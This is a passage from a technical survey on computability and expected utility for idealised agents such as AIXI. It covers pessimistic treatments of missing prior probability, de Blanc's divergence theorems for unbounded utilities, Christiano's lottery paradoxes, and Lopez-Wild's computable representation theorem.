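In the perilous environment they disagree, since the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. The worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step, so the risky policy gets at least 1 in total. It gets an extra 1 at step t with probability 2⁻ᵗ, which adds 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3. Wyeth and Hutter note only that the pessimistic value is above 2/3, but it is 4/3, so the risky policy is better.

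| Treatment of the missing probability | Risky policy | Safe policy |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 2/3 | 1 |
| Worst continuation, possible rewards 1 and 2 | 4/3 | 1 |
| Worst continuation, possible rewards 0, 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Rescaling the other probabilities to add up to 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the third row, adding 0 to the list of possible rewards reverses the pessimistic rule's ranking, even though this environment never gives a reward of 0. But shifting every possible reward by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. For example, subtracting 3 from each lowers both of the rule's values by 3.

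### Which values a program can approach from below

As with the button goals, Wyeth and Hutter need the utility function to be continuous to guarantee that an optimal policy exists. If finite histories have utilities of their own, the condition must also cover them. Dying after a very long time must then have nearly the same utility as any endless history with the same long beginning. A utility of 1 for surviving forever and 0 for dying at any time breaks this condition. The pessimistic rule needs no extra assumption, because if the utilities of all histories that share their first n steps differ by at most ε, then so do the lowest utilities among their continuations.

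Their other main theorem applies when the utility function is continuous, non-negative and lower semicomputable, and the probabilities are lower semicomputable, as they are for AIXI's prior. The pessimistic value of a policy is then lower semicomputable if the policy adds no further uncomputability, as in the cases that matter here. The highest value that any policy can reach is also lower semicomputable.

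The proof first shows that a program can approach m(x) from below. If every continuation of x has a utility above some number q, the program can confirm this for each continuation after reading finitely many of its steps. By Kőnig's lemma, a single finite depth is enough for all of them, so the program can confirm that m(x) ≥ q. The proof then cuts histories off at n steps, values each prefix x at m(x), and lets n grow.

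We can see why the estimates never have to fall by writing the pessimistic value as

m(start) + Σ ν(x) × [m(x) − m(x⁻)],

where the sum runs over all non-empty prefixes and x⁻ is x without its last step. A longer prefix has fewer continuations, so its worst one is at least as good, and every bracket is zero or more. When a program discovers more probability for some prefix, the total can only rise. In the example with A and B, the sum is 4 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. If a newly found program raised the probability of A to 0.6, the value would increase to 7.6. Better estimates of m cannot lower the total either, because it is also a weighted average of the values m(x). For the best attainable value, the program considers every deterministic policy up to the cut-off and keeps the highest estimate so far.

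Under the death reading, the bracket in the same formula is the discounted reward for the latest step, which may be negative. If it is, the estimate falls when we find that the environment is more likely to continue. When all rewards are zero or negative, the value is upper semicomputable and usually not lower semicomputable. The pessimistic value doesn't have this problem, because we can add a constant to make all the utilities non-negative, apply the theorem, and subtract the constant again.

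The theorem also covers some uncomputable utility functions. One example is the utility function for the version of the halting quiz that gives credit only for correct yes answers. It is continuous and lower semicomputable, so a program can approximate the pessimistic value of any computable policy from below. The theorem does not cover the full quiz, which also gives credit for correct no answers, but an optimal policy still exists because the utility function is continuous.

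### What this gives an agent that has to act

The improvement helps little in choosing actions, because Leike and Hutter's ε-optimal version of AIXI only needs values to be limit computable. Under the death reading, values are limit computable even with negative rewards, because a program can approximate the positive and negative parts separately and subtract one from the other.

An agent also cannot use rising estimates to tell which of two actions is better, because the action with the lower estimate may still overtake the other, as with the two levers. Wyeth and Hutter do avoid dividing by the probability of the past observations, because they compare only the part of the integral that covers histories consistent with the past. Leaving out the denominator does not change which action is best, since it is the same for every action. A policy that is optimal at the start remains optimal later,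 except after prefixes it has probability zero of reaching.

Estimates that rise toward the true value do help with AIXItl, which follows only programs that provably never overestimate their own value. Stopping such an estimate early never gives a number that is too high. As AIXItl's limits on program length, running time and proof length grow, it can find programs whose estimates come closer and closer to the best attainable value, provided its proof system is strong enough to verify that they are never too high. If the natural estimates only fall toward the true value, stopping early may give a number that is too high, so AIXItl would never accept the program.

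### Whether ignorance calls for pessimism

Wyeth and Hutter point out that treating missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. An agent could just as coherently assume the best continuation, or some average of the best and worst. In the example with A and B, assuming the best would give 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. An agent cannot steer events that it cannot predict, so it may reasonably expect them to turn out worse than those it controls, but this supports expecting mediocre results, which are usually far better than the worst possible.

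One reply from the theory of preferences is that the worst-case rule follows from natural axioms, as *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published the best-known set in 1989, and one of its axioms concerns hedging. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions, and an agent is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black. The axiom requires the agent to like a coin toss between the two bets at least as much as either bet, since the toss gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Someone who is hopeful about unknown urns would reject this axiom. The axioms thus show that a cautious agent can be consistent, but its caution comes from the hedging axiom and not from ignorance alone.

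Wyeth and Hutter suggest looking for a justified way to rescale the remaining probabilities instead, as Solomonoff did. In the example with A and B, 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.625 and 0.375, and the expected utility is 7.75. But rescaling divides by a sum that a program can approximate only from below. Leike and Hutter (2017) show that the rescaled universal prior is limit computable but neither lower nor upper semicomputable, so the theorem about rising values no longer applies.

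It is also possible to build a prior with no missing probability in the first place. Wyeth, Aram Ebtekar and Hutter do this for sequence prediction in *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* (August 2026). They cannot filter out the defective programs, so they repair them. The method treats a program's output as a list of ever narrower ranges for the probability of each string:

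1. At stage t, accept the ranges one at a time, in a fixed order. Stop at the first that the program fails to produce within t steps, or that conflicts with the laws of probability.
2. Use a fixed rule to choose a proper probability distribution that fits every range accepted so far.
3. Average the distributions chosen for all the programs, with weights that add up to 1.

If a program computes a proper distribution, the choices converge to it. If it doesn't, only finitely many of its ranges are accepted, and the choice eventually stops changing. The resulting mixture is limit computable, although Hutter and Andrei Muchnik had conjectured that no mixture of this kind could be. The mixture is not designed to be approximated from below, but Wyeth doubts that this matters much, since the universal prior loses that property once an agent conditions on what it has seen. If the construction also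 works for environments that respond to actions, an agent could use any continuous utility function without having to assign utilities to finite histories.

This leaves open which prior an ideal agent should have. AIXI Labs, a research organisation that Wyeth and colleagues announced in July 2026, lists among its open questions how to properly rescale the universal prior and whether some other limit computable predictor is better than Solomonoff's.

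Wyeth and Hutter say they plan to study utility functions higher in the arithmetical hierarchy. Their June 2026 paper, *The arithmetic hierarchy of real functions*, lays some of the groundwork by introducing the classification of uncomputable functions whose inputs and outputs are real numbers. It does not cover utility functions of this kind, and by mid-August Wyeth had not announced a sequel that does. The full halting quiz would be a natural test case. Its stage-by-stage guesses converge uniformly, so its expected utility under AIXI's prior is still limit computable. A discontinuous function such as the long-run average reward may not even have an optimal policy.

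### Programs with finite memory

Hibbard avoids the halting problem by changing the prior. Hibbard argues that, according to current physics, the universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits of information, so infinite sets only complicate the theory of agents. The agent considers only programs with finite memory, which may use random numbers, and its history ends after some large number of steps T.

It is decidable whether a program with bounded memory gets stuck. A deterministic program with m bits of memory, counting everything that changes while it runs, has at most 2ᵐ states. If it runs for more than 2ᵐ steps without output or new input, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. If the program uses random numbers, the agent can instead map its finite set of states and check which can be reached from which. The agent can therefore detect and discard every stuck program, so no probability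 need be lost.

The check is possible in principle, but even 300 bits of memory allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. Finite memory also excludes some simple patterns, such as the endless digits of pi, because a deterministic program with finite memory and no input must eventually repeat itself. A program with enough memory can still print the digits up to step T.

After each history h, Hibbard's agent picks the single program q that maximises 2^−|q| × P(h | q), whereas AIXI averages over all its programs. Here |q| is the program's length in bits and P(h | q) is the probability that it produces the observations in h, given the actions. The agent then plans as if q were true. This makes the calculation finite but gives the agent no reason to find out which program is right. For example, if only one of two levers works and the agent doesn't know which, AIXI takes into account what it would learn from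 the first pull, while Hibbard's agent assumes that a particular lever works and plans accordingly.

The resources needed to find q still grow exponentially with the length of the history, so a real agent has to approximate. Hibbard's proposal for this is an agent that learns to predict its own results. For each past action, it records the discounted utility that followed, rescaled to allow for the steps that have not happened yet. Its model then learns to predict these records along with the observations, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted value. It never simulates the future beyond its next action, and it can learn from experience how much extra computing power tends to raise its utility. (Chess programs show a similar regularity, since their ratings rise predictably with the depth of their search.)

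Defining utility in terms of the agent's model is circular, because the model is also learning to predict utility. Hibbard avoids this by computing utility from the model of an earlier time step. The result still only approximates what the designers intended, because the agent learns its model from limited experience with limited computing power. Hibbard regards those limits as more serious problems for real agents than undecidability, and warns that they could lead an agent to act against its designers' intentions.

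## Unbounded utility under a prior over all programs

The expected utilities in the last two sections existed, even where no program could compute them, because utility was bounded. AIXI's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a continuous utility function must be bounded if there are finitely many actions and observations. If utility is unbounded, its expected value may not exist, even if a program can compute the utility of every outcome exactly.

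The oldest example is the St. Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in 1713, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins 2ᵏ if this happens on toss k, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ. If the player's utility equals the winnings, each possible length of the game adds 1 to the expected utility, and the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … grows without limit.

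A program that ignores St. Petersburg games of more than n tosses values the game at n. If the alternative is a guaranteed 25, the program takes the 25 when n = 20 and plays when n = 30, although only about one game in a million lasts more than 20 tosses. An agent could ignore very late presses of Demski's button because they were improbable and worth no more than early ones. In the St. Petersburg game, the prize doubles each time the probability halves, so the choice of cut-off determines the decision.

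### Short programs that print huge numbers

The universal prior allows much faster growth than this, because a short program can print an enormous number. In 1962 Tibor Radó defined the busy beaver function, which maps n to the largest number that a Turing machine with n states can print before it halts. Andreev (2017), in *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity*, studies a version that depends less on the details of the machine, where B(n) is the largest number that any program of at most n bits prints.

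B eventually exceeds every computable function f. As in the proof of Chaitin's theorem, a program can store the number n in about log₂ n bits. For large n, a program shorter than n bits can therefore compute f(n) and print f(n) + 1.

### De Blanc's two theorems

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that sends a number to an unknown environment and gets a number back. The agent already knows the replies to finitely many inputs and is thinking about a new input k. The theorem has three assumptions:

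- Every computable environment that fits the known replies has a positive probability.
- Some program calculates a positive lower bound on each of these probabilities from the environment's place in a list of all programs.
- Some program calculates a lower bound on the size of each reply's utility, whether positive or negative, and these bounds grow without limit.

The expected utility of sending k is then a sum that does not converge. The proof runs as follows:

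1. Take any program that prints a number N, and build an environment around it. The environment gives the known replies to the old inputs. When it receives k, it runs the program, waits for N, and then searches for a reply whose utility is at least N in size.
2. This construction is mechanical, so another program can calculate a lower bound on the environment's probability. Let q(x) be the largest reciprocal of these bounds among the first x programs on the list, rounded up. The function q is computable.
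3. Let b(x) be the largest number that any of the first x programs prints. Like the busy beaver function, b exceeds every computable function infinitely often, so it exceeds q infinitely often.
4. Whenever b(x) exceeds q(x), the program that prints b(x) gives an environment with a probability of at least 1/q(x) and a utility of at least b(x) in size. The environment therefore contributes at least 1 to the sum, or at most −1.

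Infinitely many environments contribute this much, so the sum cannot settle.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the result to an agent that acts forever and whose utility depends on its infinite sequence of observations. De Blanc calls a utility function computably unbounded from above if some program can take certain prefixes of this sequence and compute lower bounds on the utility of every continuation, and these bounds can be arbitrarily large. The expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined. If the utility function is computably unbounded both from above and from below, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

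The jackpot environments in this proof yield high utility regardless of what the agent does, so the theorem covers every policy. Further observations can't rule out all of these environments, because for any past, some reproduce it exactly and yield high utility later. The theorem applies after every prefix whose continuations still have computably unbounded utility.

The utility function does not have to be computable. Suppose the utility is t if a light first comes on at step t, and 0 if it never does. No program can compute this function, for the same reason as with the button. But a program that detects the light at step t can guarantee a utility of t, so the theorem applies.

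With the universal prior, we can reach the same conclusion without the busy beaver function. For each m, an environment can search for an outcome worth at least 2ᵐ. A self-delimiting program can specify m in about 2 log₂ m bits, so if the rest of the program takes 1,000 bits, the environment has a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰/m². It contributes at least 2ᵐ times this weight to the expected utility, which is above 1 from m = 1,020 onwards. De Blanc needs the busy beaver function to cover priors whose weights shrink much faster, provided a program can bound them.

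Making utility depend on the world instead of on the agent's observations puts it outside de Blanc's 2009 theorem, but expected utility can still fail to converge. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* sketches why this happens for someone who values each happy life equally. For each m, consider a program that reproduces everything the agent has observed so far and then simulates a long happy life m↑↑↑m times. (3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below.) As m grows, the program's weight again falls only about as fast as 1/m², while the number of lives grows far faster.

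### Dropping an assumption

De Blanc's result depends on each of its assumptions. If the agent considers only finitely many deterministic environments, the expected utility is a finite sum of finite numbers. Hibbard's agent has only finitely many possible histories, so its expected utility is also finite.

The second assumption, a computable lower bound on the probabilities, can fail even if every environment has a positive probability. For example, the nth environment in the 2007 setting could have a weight of 2⁻ⁿ divided by 1 plus the largest absolute utility it yields on the first n inputs. For any input k, the nth environment contributes at most 2⁻ⁿ when n ≥ k, and only finitely many environments come earlier, so the expected utility is finite. A program can find these weights only by running the environments. Some programs on the list never reply, and no general method can identify them,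 so no program can compute a positive lower bound for every entry.

The third assumption excludes utilities that are unbounded but grow too slowly for a program to guarantee it. Suppose the agent observes one number, whose probability comes from the universal prior. Andreev defines BP′(n) as the smallest N such that the numbers above N have a total probability below 2⁻ⁿ, and shows that BP′ outgrows every computable function. Let the utility of observing N be the number of positive whole numbers n for which BP′(n) is below N. This utility has no upper limit, but its expected value is

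P(N > BP′(1)) + P(N > BP′(2)) + … < 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1.

The utility is upper semicomputable because a program can approximate BP′ from below, and therefore its inverse from above. The expected value also stays finite after the agent learns any evidence to which it had given a positive probability p, because this multiplies the other probabilities by at most 1/p.

*The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009) uses Chaitin's theorem to show that for any well-known mathematical theory there is a number n such that the theory cannot prove that any particular number exceeds the nth value of Radó's function. If utility is the inverse of Radó's function, it grows so slowly that the theory cannot prove that any particular outcome is worth n or more.

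De Blanc gives Kolmogorov complexity as another example of an unbounded utility with a finite expectation. The theorem doesn't apply to it, because no program can list arbitrarily high lower bounds on complexity. The expectation is finite if the ith program has weight 2⁻ⁱ, as in de Blanc's example of a prior, because the complexity of the program's output grows only like log i. But the expectation is infinite under the universal prior. A number n has complexity K(n) of at most about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n, and it contributes about K(n) × 2^−K(n) to the expectation, which is at least a constant times 1/(n log n). The sum of 1/(n log n) diverges, so the theorem's condition on utility is not necessary for divergence.

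### Estimates with nothing to converge to

An agent might still try to approximate its expected utility by running more programs for longer. Suppose the kth program it finds has probability 2⁻ᵏ and pays 4ᵏ, after the left lever if k is odd and after the right lever if k is even. Each program then adds 2ᵏ to the estimate for one of the levers:

| Programs found | Left | Right | Lever with the higher estimate |
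|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | left |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | right |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | left |
| 4 | 10 | 20 | right |
| 5 | 42 | 20 | left |
| 6 | 42 | 84 | right |

The gap keeps growing in this case, so no tolerance is large enough to stop the switching. The choice between AIXI's two levers also kept changing, but the gap shrank, so a small tolerance stopped the switching with little loss.

The ranking also depends on the order of the search, even though changing the order doesn't change the programs or their probabilities. If the agent finds two left-lever programs for every right-lever one, starting with the left, the left lever is ahead at every stage. If some payoffs are negative, the estimates can also jump from hugely positive to hugely negative.

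The jumps may be so far apart that the estimates seem to have settled. As Andreev notes, the longest time that an n-bit program can run before halting is about B(n), up to a constant change in n, so no computable waiting time guarantees that all the short programs with large payoffs have finished. Unlike the guesses for a limit computable quantity, these estimates also have no correct value to converge to, since both levers have an infinite expectation.

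### A lottery that is better than itself

Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, uses only preferences between lotteries to show that the difficulty does not come from infinite sums. One of the argument's principles is dominance: replacing every part of a lottery with something better makes the whole lottery better, even if it has infinitely many parts.

Consider a lottery with prizes 0, 1, 3, 9, 27, … and probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32, …. Replace each prize with an even chance of 0 or the next prize on the list. Every replacement is an improvement, because each prize is worth more than twice the one before. By dominance, the new lottery must be better than the old one. But the new lottery gives 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4 (half the old chance of 0), 3 with probability 1/8 (half the old chance of 1), and so on. This is the same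 as the old lottery, so dominance implies that the lottery is better than itself.

If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, a weaker principle is enough for a contradiction. The principle is that a mixture of lotteries that are all worse than some fixed outcome is also worse than that outcome, and similarly for better. Let the prizes be 1, −3, 9, −27, 81, … with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32, …. If we pair them from the start, the first pair gives a two-thirds chance of 1 and a one-third chance of −3, which averages −1/3, and every later pair averages less. If we leave the first prize on its own and pair the rest, the first prize is worth 1, the next pair averages 1, and every later pair averages more. The lottery is therefore both worse and better than 0.

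Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs showed in 2020 that an agent with such preferences can also harm itself by learning something true. Suppose it holds a ticket for a St. Petersburg game that someone has already played. If it learns that the ticket won any finite amount, such as 1,024, it will pay 100 to swap it for a ticket to a new game, because the new game has infinite expected value. It knows in advance that it would do this whatever the result. Finding out would therefore leave it with a new ticket and 100 less, so it would pay 50 to avoid finding out.

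Several commenters on Christiano's post rejected the assumption that agents have preferences over every infinite lottery. One argued that unbounded utilities are acceptable if extreme outcomes are improbable enough for the expected value to exist. Mixing finitely many such lotteries, or conditioning one on an event with positive probability, gives another lottery of the same kind. But the same commenter thinks only bounded computable utility functions have an expected value under the universal prior, so this reply requires a different prior. Christiano also thinks realistic beliefs already have the problem, because the expected number of happy people diverges under Christiano's own beliefs about the world.

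Others suggested allowing only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Christiano asks in what sense all the other outcomes then exist. Someone may face infinitely many possible decisions, each with finitely many outcomes, but their parents' choices affected all of those decisions, so the parents faced an infinite mixture of these finite lotteries.

### Putting a limit on utility

The simplest remedy, which de Blanc also recommends considering, is a bounded utility function, because its expected value exists under any proper probability distribution. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, objects that this changes how we rank ordinary finite options just to avoid a technical problem with infinite ones. With a bounded utility function, we can no longer hold that creating one more happy life is equally good however many others there are.

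For example, let the utility of N happy lives be 1 − 2^(−N/10¹⁰). A world with 100 billion lives already has a utility of about 0.999. In that world, an agent with this utility function would refuse a gamble with a 99.9 per cent chance of doubling the number of lives and a 0.1 per cent chance of losing them all. But an agent that values each life equally would accept the gamble even if the chance of losing everyone were 49 per cent. Many people would find both attitudes hard to accept, so this example is not a strong argument for either side.

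The agent's choice also depends on where we set the bound. If we cap the lever payoffs in the table at 64, the left lever is worth 12.7 and the right one 9.3. With a cap of 256, they are worth 20.7 and 25.3, so the ranking reverses. It reverses again each time the cap quadruples. The capped utilities never exceed the true ones, but the guarantee for cautious cut-offs also required fixed bounds on utility, so we can't rely on it here.

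Capping utility at 10¹⁰⁰ keeps the total contribution of the jackpot environments with weights of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰/m² below 10⁻²⁰⁰. A cap of 10⁴⁰⁰ lets them contribute more than 10⁹⁰, which would outweigh all everyday concerns. Christiano is less worried about large finite bounds. If a vast amount of utility is possible, an agent can sensibly try to make it more likely by keeping its options open and learning more about its situation.

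A simpler rule is to ignore outcomes with very small probabilities. Christiano objects that this breaks dominance even for finite lotteries. An agent that ignores chances below one in a million would care about a one-in-a-million chance of a prize, but not when that chance is only one part of a larger lottery, because the prize's overall probability is then below the cutoff.

### Making large payoffs improbable

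We can lower the probability of environments that offer large payoffs instead of changing the utility function. The prior that divided each weight by the environment's largest utility is one example of this approach. Such a reduction is called a leverage penalty, because the original idea was that an agent is very unlikely to be able to affect an enormous number of people.

The penalty makes beliefs depend on preferences. Two agents with the same evidence but different goals could disagree about which world they live in. The penalty also makes some truths very hard to accept. If it is proportional to the payoff, an agent needs about 100 extra bits of evidence, such as 100 correctly predicted coin tosses, before it takes a payoff of 10³⁰ as seriously as a payoff of 1. For a payoff of 2^1,000,000, it would need a million bits.

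Christiano argues that a leverage penalty does not address the value of whole worlds. If one decision could affect an enormous number of people, then a world could also contain that many people, each making everyday decisions. Such a world has as much at stake, although nobody in it has unusual influence. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* raises a related problem for penalties based on the idea that the agent could be anyone in the world. If beings that make no decisions can matter morally, a program can fill the world with them without making the agent's position any more unusual.

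A prior can penalize long computations without referring to utility directly, for example by dividing each program's weight by the number of steps it takes. If utility counts simulated lives and each life takes at least one step, a program's utility cannot exceed its running time, so the expected utility is finite. But if a program can specify its utility by writing a number in binary, it can specify about 2ᵗ in t steps, and the expected utility still diverges.

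A penalty of 2⁻ᵗ for a program that runs for t steps would also make expected utility finite, but it would make a world that lasts 100 steps longer about 10³⁰ times less likely. Whatever the agent had seen so far, it would expect the world to end almost at once. A penalty strong enough to make expected utility finite can thus lead to absurd predictions about ordinary events.

### Comparing actions without expected values

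An agent only needs to know which action is better, and the difference between two utilities can have an expected value even when neither utility does. If two tickets depend on the same St. Petersburg game but one pays 1 more, the difference between their payouts is always 1. In Kosoy's gamble, the uncomputable number Ω cancelled in the same way. The jackpots in de Blanc's 2009 proof cancel too, because they pay out regardless of what the agent does. But we can modify them so that some pay out only if the agent's first action is left and the others only if it is right. The sum of the differences then has infinitely many terms above 1 and infinitely many below −1, so it does not converge either.

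Ord keeps the infinite sums but gives them more precise values, using the hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers with infinitely large and infinitely small ones. In this system 1 + 1 + 1 + … equals an infinite number ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω. A 50% chance of playing the St. Petersburg game is therefore worth half as much as playing it for certain, whereas under the usual theory both are worth +∞.

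This expected value depends on the order in which we add its terms. If we add the terms for the St. Petersburg game toss by toss, we get ω. Ord instead goes through the utility levels 1, 2, 3, 4, … in turn, most of which have probability zero, and gets log₂ ω rounded down, which is infinitely smaller. A prior over programs has no obvious order for the sum, since a different reference machine would list the programs differently.

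Even with a fixed order, the levers in the table have no definite ranking. A hyperreal number represents an endless sequence of partial sums, and one is larger than another if its sequence is ahead at a "large" set of positions. An ultrafilter determines which sets count as large. The left lever is ahead at odd positions and the right lever at even ones, so the left lever ranks higher under some ultrafilters and the right lever under others. Ord accepts that such comparisons are indeterminate. Choosing one ultrafilter would settle them all, but nobody can specify an ultrafilter of the required kind in finitely many words, so a program could not use one. Christiano adds that extending the real numbers does not avoid the impossibility results. Ord's method gives the lottery with prizes 0, 1, 3, 9, … a single value, so it cannot satisfy dominance for infinite mixtures.

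Another of Christiano's commenters would replace that principle with stochastic dominance, which ranks one lottery above another if its chance of reaching each level of utility is at least as high, and higher for some level. This correctly ranks a St. Petersburg game with doubled prizes above the original, but it leaves many pairs of lotteries unranked. The left lever has a 2/3 chance of yielding at least 4 and a 1/6 chance of yielding at least 16, while the right lever has a 1/3 chance of each. Neither lever dominates the other, so the agent needs some further rule.

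Christiano would prefer to give up unbounded utilities. For people unwilling to do so, Christiano suggests giving up both probabilities as a description of uncertainty and preferences between lotteries. They would instead start from preferences about uncertain states of affairs and develop new methods for analysing them. In a later addition to the post, Christiano is more open to violations of dominance but still considers them a serious drawback. Christiano does not provide a replacement for probability, and one commenter doubts that any would be satisfactory.

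## Whether an agent's choices fix a computable utility function

Decision theorists often start from an agent's preferences and derive a utility function that fits them, rather than starting from the utility function as in the cases so far. This approach helps answer what it would mean for a computable agent to have uncomputable preferences, a question Demski raises in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. In the essay's comments, Demski says that people who like to assume things are computable find this idea hard to understand, unless the brain itself is uncomputable.

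John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known derivation in the 1940s. Their agent ranks gambles, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and the ranking satisfies three axioms:

- Ordering: the agent can compare any two gambles, and if it ranks P at least as high as Q and Q at least as high as R, it ranks P at least as high as R.
- Independence: mixing the same third gamble into two others, in the same proportion, does not change their order.
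- No infinite differences: if Q ranks between P and R, some mixture of P and R is worse than Q and some other mixture is better.

A ranking of gambles with finitely many possible outcomes satisfies these axioms if and only if some utility function gives the higher-ranked gamble in every pair the higher expected value. The function is unique once we choose a zero and a unit. In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) used the proof assistant Lean to check the proofs of existence and uniqueness.

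The classical proof assigns utility 0 to some gamble R and 1 to a better gamble S. The utility of any gamble Q ranked between them is the unique number α such that the agent is indifferent between Q and a gamble that yields S with probability α and R otherwise. *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* (Lopez-Wild, 2024) points out that the proof uses a continuity argument to show that α exists, but does not give a way to calculate it. The axioms allow α to be Ω, the probability that a random program halts. An agent with only three possible outcomes can therefore have an uncomputable utility function, although no program could then make all its choices.

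### Finding a utility by comparison

Suppose the worst outcome, R, has utility 0 and the best, S, has utility 1. To find the utility of Q, we can ask whether the agent prefers Q to an even chance of R or S. If it does, the utility of Q is above 0.5, and the next question uses a 75 per cent chance of S. If it prefers the even chance, the next question uses 25 per cent. Each answer halves the interval that contains the utility, so ten answers narrow the interval to a width of 1/1,024, or about 0.001.

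This method fails if the utility of Q is exactly 0.5. As with AIXI's two levers, a program can eventually confirm a difference but never an exact tie, so the program will wait forever for the first answer.

Overlapping intervals avoid the problem. The program runs two searches in parallel, one for proof that Q is better than the mixture with α = 1/3 and one for proof that Q is worse than the mixture with α = 2/3. At least one of these claims is true, so at least one search succeeds. The program keeps the upper two-thirds of the interval if the first search finishes first, or the lower two-thirds if the second does, and then repeats the step. If both claims are true, the choice of interval depends on which search is faster, but the utility lies in both intervals.

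Narrowing the interval to less than 0.001 now takes 18 rounds. Placing the two cuts at 49 and 51 per cent of the interval reduces this to 11 rounds, but a round can take longer because the program may have to detect a smaller difference.

The method also works without a best or worst outcome. If Q is better than S, we can mix Q with R. For example, if the agent is indifferent between S and a lottery with a one-quarter chance of Q and a three-quarters chance of R, Q has utility 4. If Q is worse than R, we mix Q with S. If the agent is indifferent between R and a lottery with a one-quarter chance of Q and a three-quarters chance of S, Q has utility −3.

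### Listing what is better and what is worse

To turn this into a theorem, Lopez-Wild has to specify what a program can find out about the agent's ranking. A simple gamble has finitely many possible outcomes from a fixed list of easily described ones, and its probabilities are fractions. Two gambles are close if one can be turned into the other by shifting outcomes slightly, apart from outcomes with a small total probability. Lopez-Wild calls a ranking computable continuous if:

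1. Whenever P is strictly better than Q, so is every gamble close enough to P, and the same holds for "worse".
2. For each simple gamble, a program can list everything strictly better than it, and a program can list everything strictly worse.

There are too many gambles to list one at a time, so the programs list neighbourhoods. Each neighbourhood contains all the gambles within some distance of a simple gamble.

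Lopez-Wild proves that if a ranking is computable continuous and satisfies the other two axioms, the agent has a computable utility function. The proof also shows how to compute this function from the agent's preferences. An economist could then use the function to predict the agent's choices, even among gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, such as normal distributions.

The first condition excludes the unbounded utilities of the previous section. Suppose one outcome has utility 0 and, for every n, an nth outcome has utility at least n. A gamble that gives the nth outcome with probability 1/n, and the outcome with utility 0 otherwise, has an expected utility of at least 1. As n grows, these gambles approach getting utility 0 for certain. Every one of them is better than a gamble with expected utility 0.5, but getting 0 for certain is worse than that gamble.

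Lopez-Wild also proves a partial converse, that every computable utility function produces a computable continuous ranking if the set of outcomes is computably compact. A set is computably compact if a program can take any list of neighbourhoods that covers it and find finitely many of them that still cover it. Histories with finitely many possible actions and observations meet this condition, by the same argument that gave them a horizon for every error bound. The theorem and its converse therefore both hold for utility functions on these histories.

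Lopez-Wild leaves open whether the converse holds without compactness. The example above shows that it can't hold for unbounded utility functions, but it holds for all bounded ones. The proof uses compactness only to find a computable number that bounds the utility function, and any bounded function is bounded by some whole number, which is computable.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given. In *Computable Qualitative Probability*, Lopez-Wild gives an algorithm that computes probabilities from an agent's judgements about which events are more likely. It is not known whether Savage's theorem, which derives utilities and probabilities together from the agent's choices, has a computable version.

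### A goal that the theorem leaves alone

The agent that wants to press the button some day satisfies all three of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. It ranks gambles by the chance that a press ever comes, which is the same as ranking them by expected utility. But its ranking is not continuous. However large n is, the agent prefers pressing on day n to a gamble with equal chances of pressing today and never pressing. As n grows, the histories with a press on day n approach the history without a press, which the agent ranks below the gamble. Lopez-Wild's theorem therefore does not apply to this agent, and it gives no reason to call the agent's preferences irrational.

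A program can easily compute the agent's choices between simple gambles if each outcome is labelled with the day of the press or with "never", because it only has to add up the probabilities of a press. It can also list every gamble that is better than a given simple one, by adding up each gamble's probabilities of a press day by day until the total exceeds the simple gamble's. But no program can list every gamble that is worse, since later days might always add to the total. In Kosoy's gamble, for example, a program can't always confirm that Ω is below a given fraction.

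A computable agent can have an uncomputable utility function, in the sense that a program can make every choice between simple gambles but no program can compute the utility of every history. This is possible even if the utility function is continuous. For example, suppose an agent picks a number k by waiting k steps. It then gets utility 2⁻ᵏ if the number of steps before it first rings a bell equals the number the kth program takes to halt, and 0 otherwise. If each outcome is labelled with the times of the pick and the ring, a program can compute its utility by running the kth program for the number of steps between them. The utility function is continuous because large values of k give little utility, and for each k at most one ringing time gives any.

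No program can compute this utility for every history. Suppose one could, and we ran it on the history in which the agent picks k and the bell stays silent, with an error bound of a quarter of 2⁻ᵏ. The program would halt after reading a finite prefix. Its answer would have to be right for every history with that prefix, including those in which the bell rings later, so no later ring could win. If the kth program had not halted by then, it would never halt, so we could solve the halting problem. Lopez-Wild's second condition rules out this case because it requires the lists to cover all gambles, not just simple ones.

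### Computable consumers

Economists asked similar questions much earlier about shoppers rather than gamblers. In 1974 Kramer proved that a finite automaton cannot pick the best option from every finite set if there are infinitely many options. Alain Lewis set out to extend this to all computer programs in *Recursive Rational Choice* (1981), and returned to the subject in *On effectively computable realizations of choice functions* (1985). According to the 1981 theorem, if an agent's options, sets of options and preferences are all computable, then except in trivial cases no program can correctly match the sets with the choices the agent makes from them.

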